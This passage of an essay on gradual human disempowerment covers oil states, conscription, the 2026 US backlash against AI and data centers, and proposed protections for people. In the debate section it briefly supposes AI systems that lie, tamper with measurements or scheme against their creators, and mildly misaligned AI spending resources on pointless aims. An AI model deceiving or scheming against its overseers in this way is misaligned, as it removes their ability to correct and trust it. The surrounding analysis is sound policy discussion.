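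Comparing Norway with a country that fared badly with oil doesn't settle the question. A reader of the essays by Drago and Laine objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to be useful examples, and that the textbook story comes nowhere near proving that good institutions alone saved Norway. This fair criticism also applies to the second reading, since nobody has shown that Norway's need for workers saved it either.

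A better test would be a country that was a strong democracy first and then stopped needing its citizens' work. The small Gulf monarchies meet only the second condition. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who do most of the work in private companies, while many citizens have government jobs. The citizens live well but can't vote their rulers out, and oil didn't take that power from them because they never had it.

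Kuwaitis have evidently had some influence over their government without being important taxpayers, but not enough to prevent emirs from suspending parliament. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, and its members have forced ministers out of office even though the state gets most of its revenue from oil. Emirs suspended parliament in 1976, 1986 and 2024, the last time for up to four years. Elections eventually resumed after the first two suspensions. Before they resumed the second time, the ruling family, exiled by the Iraqi occupation and in need of its citizens' loyalty, had promised to restore the constitution.

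### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers have needed people as soldiers as well as taxpayers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers had to bargain with the people who could supply men and money for their wars, and that they granted rights and representation as part of these bargains. Kulveit and colleagues draw on his work to argue that the need for a motivated army gave states a reason to educate people and extend their political rights.

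Technology changed how many soldiers rulers needed. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) measured the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*. In the nineteenth century, railroads let states move and feed enormous armies. In the late twentieth, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, nearly 9 percent of its population. It now has about 1.3 million on active duty, or 0.4 percent. This is one of the closest parallels to automation, because machines reduced the state's need for a whole category of people.

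Military service often helped people gain the vote. Swedish campaigners used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote", and most men there gained the vote in 1909, eight years after a law expanded conscription. Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men under 21 to fight in Vietnam. But military service didn't guarantee anyone a say in government. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906, after a lost war and a revolution. In both world wars, the American army drafted Black Southerners who could not vote at home.

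Mass armies also seem to have led to higher taxes on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that people considered such taxes fair when the state was sending everyone else's sons to fight while business owners profited from the war. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918.

*Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012) compared the effects of mass mobilization and of extending the vote on inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000. It found very strong evidence that mobilization raised these taxes and little evidence that the wider vote did. This supports the dependence argument, since voters seem to have won higher taxes on the rich when the state also needed them to fight.

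### What happened after conscription ended

Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960. The United States ended its draft in 1973, France released its last conscripts in 2001, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. None of these countries took the vote away from anyone as a result. Britain even lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, nine years after its last call-up.

High taxes on the rich did not last as long. The top rate of American income tax was 70 percent when the draft ended and 28 percent by 1988. Scheve and Stasavage think the case for taxing the rich so heavily became less persuasive once the state no longer demanded a comparable sacrifice from everyone else. But slow growth in the 1970s and the greater ease of moving money abroad are also plausible causes, and Sweden cut its top rate sharply in 1991, when it still had conscription. Voters also did not lose out in every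 way, since spending on pensions, health care and other social programs grew faster than the economy in most rich countries in the decades after 1960.

The public may also have become less inclined to restrain its leaders from going to war. Horowitz and Levendusky's *Drafting Support for War* (2011) found in survey experiments that people were less willing to support a war that involved conscription. A government that fights with volunteers therefore faces less opposition, and one that fights with machines might face less still. People keep their vote but have less reason to use it against the war. The dependence argument describes a different weakness, in which people want to resist but lack the means.

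### How far these cases carry over to AI

The oil states are the best evidence for the worry that checks weaken as people lose leverage, but most of that evidence is about dictatorships that failed to become democratic. The more pressing question about AI is whether existing democracies would decay. Norway and the end of conscription are more relevant to that question, and both are fairly encouraging.

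Neither involved anything like full automation, however. When rich countries stopped drafting young men, they still needed these men as workers and taxpayers, and often needed them to be better educated than before. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the need for an educated workforce helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations. Men who were no longer needed as soldiers still had leverage as workers, but AI could replace people in both roles at once.

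Oil states have likewise always needed some people, if only as laborers, officials and soldiers. Their independence from the public can be temporary, because the money that pays for it may run out. Ross cites a study of Jordan, which relied partly on foreign aid and on money its citizens sent home from abroad. When both fell in the 1980s, demands for political representation grew, and in 1989 the country held its first general election in more than twenty years. A government that relied on AI might never face such a shortfall unless the technology or its suppliers failed.

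There are also reasons to expect AI to be a weaker curse than oil. An oil field stays valuable with little effort from its owner, but an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors. If competition pushes prices down toward costs, much of the benefit will go to customers, leaving less profit for a government to live on. AI profits also go to companies first, as most oil profits did before the 1970s. Andersen and Ross find no strong evidence that oil harmed democracy in that earlier period. A government would have to tax or seize AI profits to become a rentier state. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, favor taxing the use of AI, but they too warn that a state living on such revenue could lose its incentive to look after its citizens.

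The effect of speed is harder to judge. Governments took over their oil industries within about a decade, but Norway has had more than fifty years to adapt to its oil, and the great powers reduced their armies over a similar period. Those decades gave parliaments time to write new rules and people time to move into other work that the state needed. No established democracy has stopped needing most of its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, let alone within ten years.

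## Is the public reaction to AI gaining or losing force so far?

By early December 2026, the public reaction to AI in the United States was much better organized than a year earlier and had won many votes, but it had produced few binding limits on AI itself. The country still needs its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so its politics in 2025 and 2026 can show how well the checks on AI work while people have most of their economic leverage, but not how well they would work without it. Even with that leverage, public concern slows AI only if it leads to organization, votes, laws and enforcement.

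### How worried are people?

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked American adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table shows the percentage who said it did, from *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). The figures for each party include independents who lean toward it.

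| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |

Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and has hardly changed since. The 2026 survey covered 3,488 people in late June and has a margin of error of about two points, so the small changes in the top row since 2023 mean little. But Democrats have grown more worried while Republicans have grown less so. If the parties keep moving apart, laws that need votes from both will become harder to pass.

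Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In 2026, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61 to 73 percent.

More people are using AI despite this worry. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026. Consumer refusal, one of the three main counter-forces, has so far done little to limit the spread of chatbots.

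Polls taken around the midterm elections of November 2026 seem to conflict on how much AI matters to voters. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal as saying that only 1 percent named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest figure for any option. But *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23 percent called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor.

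Both results can be true, because someone who voted mainly because of high prices would not pick AI from a list of issues but might well call data centers a major factor if a pollster asked about them directly. The exit poll probably overstates how many votes the issue changed. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, most Republicans opposed a new data center near them but voted for Republican candidates anyway. Politicians can expect most voters to approve if they restrict AI, but may lose few votes outside close races if they don't.

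### Local opposition to data centers

AI models run in data centers, large buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity and often water. Residents who can't do much about the models can still object to a data center near them. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of American projects between late March and June 2025. Its first report had counted $64 billion over a much longer period. Both totals include delayed projects that companies may still build, so they are a better measure of conflict than of how much computing power the opposition has prevented.

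In 2026, opponents of data centers began to use the ballot. In April, Port Washington, a small Wisconsin city, voted on what Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) calls a first-of-its-kind measure. Sixty-six percent voted to require voter approval for special tax districts worth over $10 million, which cities can use to help finance data centers.

By mid-November, American voters had decided 47 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 46 of them, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), a count for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Four more votes were due in December. Most of the measures came from residents rather than city councils. Of the 38 measures listed in September in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026), 31 had reached the ballot by citizens'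 petition.

Forty-one of these votes took place on November 3, and *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts them by type. Of the 40 that went against the developers, nine were only advisory and had no legal force. In the others, voters approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses, among other limits, and rejected several proposals that would have allowed construction. Many of the partial bans apply only to centers above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts of electricity, but they still block the largest AI data centers, which use hundreds of megawatts.

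A vote against data centers also does little about those already built or approved. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, state law often protects existing approvals, and owners of existing centers may even benefit from new limits, because reduced competition could let them charge higher rents.

Some of the limits may last. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban on data centers that future city councils can't overturn, even if developers fund friendlier candidates' campaigns, as one supporter told Governing. But the developer of the proposed center had already withdrawn in March, and nobody formally campaigned against the measure.

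Opponents have found it harder to win statewide. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to stop issuing permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. At least 21 towns and cities in Maine passed similar restrictions, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities*. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, promised during his reelection campaign to stop issuing new permits, though he had earlier said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". The state shut down its automatic permit system only after the advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some new permits, Nazzaro and Frazin report. Officials had not fully applied the limit they announced, and it became more effective because someone outside the government checked.

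Competition between places also weakens local bans. A developer that can't build in one town can try the next, and the US has more than 35,000 towns, cities and townships. States such as Ohio have offered tax breaks to attract data centers, and a town that refuses a data center gives up the revenue. After the Monterey Park vote, an industry group told Governing that the area was signaling it was "closed for business". A town that had lost many jobs to AI might be less willing to turn away a large taxpayer, so job losses could weaken this check even though residents don't need jobs to vote.

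The opposition is also not mainly about AI replacing workers. In August 2026 researchers surveyed 1,000 adults and asked those who opposed local data centers to explain why in their own words. Their Talking Points Memo article, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, reports that 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent the effects on their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Some of the others may also distrust AI, and CBS News finds that people who expect it to do more harm than good are more likely to oppose a center near them. But a company could address many of the complaints by supplying its own power and using little water, and still replace just as many workers.

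Congress may respond similarly. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect other customers from the cost of supplying data centers with power, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such a law could give angry residents much of what they want without slowing the spread of AI.

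### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress on November 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also gained six governorships. Several winners had campaigned against data centers, including Sherrod Brown, who won an Ohio Senate seat, and Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas.

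Democrats would probably have gained seats without AI. The president's party usually loses midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. In the August survey, opponents of local data centers preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 percent to 25. Opposing data centers was still linked to planning to vote for Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have decided to vote for a Democrat first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centers.

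The candidates' behavior is in some ways better evidence of the public's leverage. Abbott and Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, both turned against data centers as the backlash grew, even though President Trump supported the data centers. Both men lost, and other politicians could conclude either that they should change their minds sooner or that changing isn't worth it. An adviser to several Democratic campaigns told Mills that the voters he met felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control," and weren't angry about anything specific that AI had done.

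### What AI money bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
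|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money worked better. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC did the same. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that all 74 of its candidates who were likely to win did so, but only 10 of the 18 in competitive races won.

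The two AI networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, based on federal records.) Bores lost the Democratic primary in June even though Public First outspent Leading the Future.

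Other lawmakers might have learned from his defeat not to regulate AI, but Leading the Future also lost some support because of it. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees strongly objected, and the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A closely linked group then spent between $4 million and $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

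Candidates backed by AI and crypto money lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the day after the election, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. But this total combines the two industries, and $64 million of crypto money went into the Ohio Senate race alone. It also includes Public First, whose side of the AI debate gained two prominent new House members with its help, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado.

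Candidates don't always do what their backers hope. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. But an industry that mainly wants to prevent new laws can succeed without controlling a majority, as long as it has enough friendly lawmakers to delay or weaken bills.

Much of the money spent in support of regulation also came from the AI industry. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI that are funded largely by technology money. By comparison, the Guardrails Alliance, which calls itself a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against one Republican candidate in North Carolina, who lost. If Anthropic's leaders changed their minds about regulation, the public would lose its best-funded ally in elections, regardless of public opinion.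 Voters have influence of their own, as the ballot measures show, but in congressional campaigns they have also benefited from a disagreement between AI companies.

### From votes to law

Opponents of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, have had a good record since 2025. Technology companies want preemption because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The White House proposed a national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement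 that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. None of these three actions is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

The election seems to have changed the bill that came closest to preempting state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of the largest models. It would have stopped states from adding requirements on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, about two weeks after her party won the House, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws in force if they protect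 people more than the federal law does. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate at which a Republican legislator from Utah called three years "a lifetime in AI." He had withdrawn his own AI safety bill earlier in the year and planned to reintroduce it.

Passing a federal law will be much harder than stopping one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need four Republicans. Trump favors light regulation, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill has to survive his veto. If everyone voted, overriding it would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders are resisting a special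 House panel on AI because it would take over some of their responsibilities.

These obstacles don't affect the two sides equally, because an employer doesn't need an act of Congress to replace staff with AI. When Congress does nothing, state laws stay in force, which helps people who want regulation, but companies can still do whatever those laws allow.

The table separates the measures that companies resisted from those that they accepted or wanted.

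| Measure | Position of companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws | Technology companies wanted it | The Senate removed it, July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed it | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Industry groups opposed the original; OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version | The governor signed it after weakening it; takes effect January 2027 |
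| Colorado's AI Act | xAI sued to stop it | The state replaced it with a weaker law, May 2026 |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | A technology trade group asked for a veto | The governor signed it, 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies signed it | Voluntary |

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue the developers of large models over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

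Governor Kathy Hochul weakened New York's RAISE Act after the legislature passed it. The version that passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers drop the prohibition and reduce the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. These fines are small for companies that raise billions of dollars, though the publicity may also deter them.

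Colorado backed down on its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled. The law aimed to stop AI from discriminating in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may not fully explain the change, since many Colorado businesses had disliked the original law from the start and the state had already postponed it.

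In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company could leave once keeping the promises became expensive.

Laws and agreements that companies accept are weak evidence of public leverage, because the companies might have done much the same anyway. They are still some evidence, because a company may support a mild law to avoid a harsher one, and it would have less reason to do so if the public had no influence. Connecticut's SB 5, which the governor signed against the industry's wishes, is stronger evidence, as are the local votes on data centers and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote. New York and Colorado are evidence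 against public leverage, because in each state a strict law became weaker before it took effect.

Competition between states weakens safety laws less than it weakens bans on data centers. New York's safety law applies to large developers that offer their models in the state, even if their offices are elsewhere, so a company would have to give up its New York customers to avoid the law. But a company can avoid a local ban on data centers by building in the next county.

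It is too early to judge how well states will enforce these laws. New York's has not taken effect, and California's is less than a year old. Enforcement also requires money and specialists, whom the companies can usually pay better, and the federal task force may challenge states in court when they try to enforce their laws. These problems would make enforcement difficult even if everyone had a job, because none of them comes from people losing economic leverage.

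### Does the same concern now buy more restraint?

The public backlash against AI has clearly grown, but so far that isn't evidence for or against the checks weakening, because resistance in the earlier model rises at first whether or not it later collapses.

Comparing resistance with concern is more informative. In the model's first version, resistance is kD(1 − D), where D is the loss of leverage and kD can stand for how much people want to resist. Resistance per unit of concern is therefore 1 − D, which falls as soon as people begin to lose leverage, even while total resistance is still rising. If k is 1 and D grows from 0.1 to 0.3, concern triples but resistance only rises from 0.09 to 0.21, so the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.7. If half of the checks' strength would survive without economic leverage, the ratio only falls from 0.95 to 0.85. A falling ratio could therefore be a warning long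 before the backlash itself began to shrink.

By a crude measure, the ratio of political action to public concern, the reaction to AI has gained force in the United States. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026. But in 2023 there were no ballot measures on data centers like Port Washington's, and by mid-November 2026 voters had favored limits in 46 such measures. California and New York also passed AI safety laws during that period.

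This is weak evidence for several reasons. Pew asks whether people are concerned, not how strongly, so someone who now expects to lose their job may care more than they did in 2023 but give the same answer. Organizing takes time, so some of the votes in 2026 may result from worries that began three years earlier. Better organization can also raise the ratio for a while even if leverage is falling. Most Americans still have jobs, so D has probably risen very little, and there has been little loss of leverage for the ratio to reflect.

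How much resistance survives people's loss of leverage also depends on what they are trying to restrain. Residents who vote against a data center use planning rules and local ballots, which don't depend on anyone needing their work. This kind of resistance could therefore survive, at least while AI companies need new sites and courts uphold the votes. But it ends once a company has built what it needs, because residents can refuse permission only before construction.

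Concern about jobs has achieved much less. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act stops an employer from replacing people with AI. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped Californian employers from relying entirely on software to discipline or fire workers. The state's unions supported the bill and business groups opposed it. Hollywood writers and dockworkers won firmer limits on automation by striking than voters have won through these laws, but strikes depend directly on the leverage that AI threatens.

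## What would still protect people who had lost their economic leverage?

Skeptics name five protections that people might keep even if nobody needed their work. People would still own the machines. Politicians could see plainly bad outcomes and stop them. Relatives, consciences and rivals could restrain owners and officials. AI systems that follow instructions could warn ordinary people, advise them and bargain for them. And a large majority that cared enough could still pass laws. Each of these is a reason to think that s, the surviving share in the earlier model, is above zero.

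The skeptical case could hold even if no single protection were reliable. If each of five protections had only a 30 percent chance of holding and they failed independently, the chance that at least one held would be about 83 percent. But they probably wouldn't fail independently. Property and legislation, for example, both need courts and police to enforce the rules, so a government that could ignore the courts would weaken both at once.

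### Power in a few hands or in nobody's

People who write about disempowerment often fail to distinguish between two outcomes. In one, a small group, such as the owners of the largest AI companies and the heads of a few governments, holds power and everyone else loses it. In the other, all people lose power, and AI systems run companies and states in ways that no person, however rich, would choose or could change.

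*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, argues that concentrated power is a real danger, but that it's hard to see how everyone could lose power if AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers and users intend. It considers this about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most important states. They would have truthful AI advisers to tell them what was coming, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. At worst, they could sit in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, then take control of whatever the delegates had won.

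That would do little to protect anyone outside the bunker. The dependence argument is about whether ordinary people keep enough leverage to protect themselves, and they could lose all of it while a few dozen others gained more. An objection that shows only that somebody will stay in charge therefore doesn't refute the argument. The same reply applies to several of the five protections.

### A debate over three conditions

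When its authors announced *Position* online, a long debate followed. One critic agreed that society looks after people partly because it relies on their labor and thinking, but expected power to pass to a few people instead of slipping away from everyone. The critic named three conditions that would make the complete loss of human power unlikely:

- AI systems don't lie egregiously or tamper with measurements when their creators try to prevent it.
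- Nobody gives AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before people are fairly confident that the systems share human values.
- No global war breaks out that states would fight even at the risk of destroying humanity.

If all three held, owners would know what their AI systems were doing and could redirect them. Senators might not understand every step of an automated government, but they could change it if it produced terrible results. The critic was least sure about honesty. He or she put the chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against them at perhaps 20 percent, and the chance of serious lying even without scheming at perhaps 10 percent.

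One of the paper's authors replied that people could be badly disempowered with all three conditions roughly intact. Honesty would probably be achievable, but much of the harm that companies do doesn't require lying, only pursuing a goal ruthlessly or carefully selecting true facts. Even if the law denied AI systems any rights, competition could push firms to let them make the decisions, and the author expected the condition about rights to fail first. The prospect of war could also do damage even if none broke out, because it already gives states a reason to cut corners.

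The critic was not persuaded and asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. If people were starving while the economy built gold statues to AI gods, the critic asked, what would keep a politician from winning on a promise to stop this? The critic wanted one plausible story, however simplified, in which power ended up with AI systems and not with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

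*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly skeptical, but it offers one story of how disempowerment could happen. About twenty companies in several rival blocs develop AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. People buy systems that flatter them and give them an edge over others. They come to accept AI spending a growing part of the economy on pointless aims of its own, and they stop wanting to hear the truth about where this leads. Some people object, but they dislike the AI business and start fewer companies in it, so they control less of the economy each year. The story is coherent, but it assumes that AI systems have worthless aims of their own and that using such systems is profitable. Without this mild misalignment, some people would get the resources that the AI systems spend on those aims.

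### People own the machines

If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who by default would be people. They wouldn't have to be good investors, since AI could invest for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among systems that anyone could copy might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. If it didn't, governments could tax the wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

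Ian Turner asked Matthew Barnett, who defends this view, whether it assumes that people earn at least as good a return on their capital as AI systems do. If they don't, AI systems might end up owning everything. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. AI systems start with 1 percent of all capital, earn 10 percent a year and reinvest everything. People's capital may grow more slowly because they invest less well or because they have to live on it.

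| Yearly growth of people's capital | Years until AI systems own half |
|---|---|
| 10% | Never; their share stays at 1% |
| 5% | 99 |
| 3% | 70 |
| 3%, plus the proceeds of a 50% tax on AI systems' income | Never; their share levels off near 29% |

A modest difference in returns can transfer most of the world's wealth within a lifetime, but a tax can stop this if people save the proceeds. AI systems also can't get ahead unless the law lets them own assets or people stop controlling what they legally own. The critic's argument therefore depends heavily on its condition about property rights.

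In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that ownership would be enough, even if people owned all the capital at the start and the transition was peaceful. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class in almost every society owned nearly all the capital, controlled politics and lived on rents. People who lived off an AI economy would be a similar aristocracy, supported by a far more productive population of machines. The landowners lost their dominance when the economy changed. Kulveit, citing the essay, concludes that it's hard to own a share of everything during radical technological change. The most valuable assets of the new economy may not exist when the change begins.

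Britain's great landowning families are a fairly good example of people who lost economic leverage. Farming fell from about a third of national income in 1801 to less than a tenth by 1901, so land alone gave them a much smaller place in the economy. In 1911 Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to permanently block legislation. Many of the families still stayed rich, particularly if they owned coalfields or the ground under a growing city.

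But the merchants and manufacturers who overtook the landowners were people, with property and, before long, votes. Their rise shows that power can pass from one group of owners to another, but it is much weaker evidence about whether power would pass to machines that can't own anything. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, predicts nearly the opposite for today's owners, that labor-replacing AI would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched. People who own almost nothing lose out under either prediction.

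The poorer half of American households hold about 2.5 percent of the country's household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve. Ownership of the newest companies may be narrower still. Philip Trammell observes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's company xAI, while an American saving for retirement through an employer's plan could not. He expects that with full automation, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous than they have ever been.

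Savings are also a weaker protection for someone who can't work. A worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may be unable to afford food. One of the paper's authors used this comparison to argue that property rights would matter more in an automated economy than they do now. A skeptic had objected that people already depend completely on the state to enforce those rights. Both are right. The state's role would be the same, but people would have nothing to fall back on if it failed.

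People may also own something in name without controlling it. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had much say over how the money was spent. The office still carries his title, but he no longer has that power. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose control without noticing. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and their successors gave way peacefully because they knew this history. On this reading, owners lose control when someone strong enough takes it from them, so slow disempowerment would look more like an ordinary struggle for power.

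### Officials who can see the damage

Gradual change gives people time to react. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that an AI takeover or a coup may be impossible to stop by the time anyone notices it, whereas people would learn about a slow loss of influence as it happened and would have better AI to help them respond. If the loss became extreme and universal, everyone would have an enormous incentive to fix it.

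The paper's author replied that politicians already leave harmful arrangements in place, including some that keep their own citizens in terrible conditions, because parties and states reward them for it. Another commenter pointed to climate change, where decades of scientific reports have led to less action than they call for. The critic answered that if coordination were so hard, the world's prosperity would be difficult to explain.

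Waiting for clear evidence is risky if losses slow down near the tipping point, as they do in the earlier model. Officials would also be judging what counts as bad. They would surely notice if they were losing control themselves, but they might consider the public's loss of influence acceptable, or not a loss at all. Relying on officials to notice problems therefore protects the public well against an outcome that ruins everyone, but much less well against one that suits officials.

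### Relatives, consciences and rivals

Owners and officials may look after people they love even if they don't need them, but this would protect few people. If 10,000 owners each took care of 150 relatives and friends, they would cover 1.5 million people, fewer than one in 5,000 people worldwide.

Moral concern could protect everyone if providing for people became cheap. One skeptic in the debate estimated that feeding all of humanity would cost around 1 percent of the world's output today, and a smaller share as the economy grew. A critic replied that feeding people is the bare minimum. Maintaining everyone's current standard of living would take roughly as much as the world produces today, the critic argued, and people and machines might still compete for land and energy for a long time.

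Foreign aid is a rough guide to how much rich people give to strangers who can't force them to. The main donor countries spent about a third of 1 percent of their national income on it in 2024. If owners were that generous, their gifts could feed everyone once the economy had grown threefold, but could keep everyone at today's living standards only after it had grown about 300-fold. Governments treat their own citizens much better than foreigners, so this estimate is probably too pessimistic for people in countries that host a large AI industry. People elsewhere would have to rely on giving closer to the foreign-aid rate.

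Rivalry can also protect people, because leaders who compete for power may court the public, expose one another's abuses or block a colleague who tries to take over. But rivalry creates much of the pressure to replace people with AI. A company that keeps five automated workers and one human may lose its investors to a fully automated one. One commenter asked whether a country that pays its citizens a generous income might similarly lose out to a rival that spends everything on power. Rivals would protect the public best where the public still has something they want, such as votes that count.

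### AI advisers and delegates

80,000 Hours' list of possible remedies includes AI delegates that would represent people's interests while remaining competitive with other AI. Skeptics expect such delegates to appear anyway. Good representation is expensive now because lawyers, lobbyists and analysts are scarce, but AI could make it very cheap. If everyone's delegate were equally capable, each could copy whatever strategy worked for others, and people could keep roughly the share of wealth and influence they started with.

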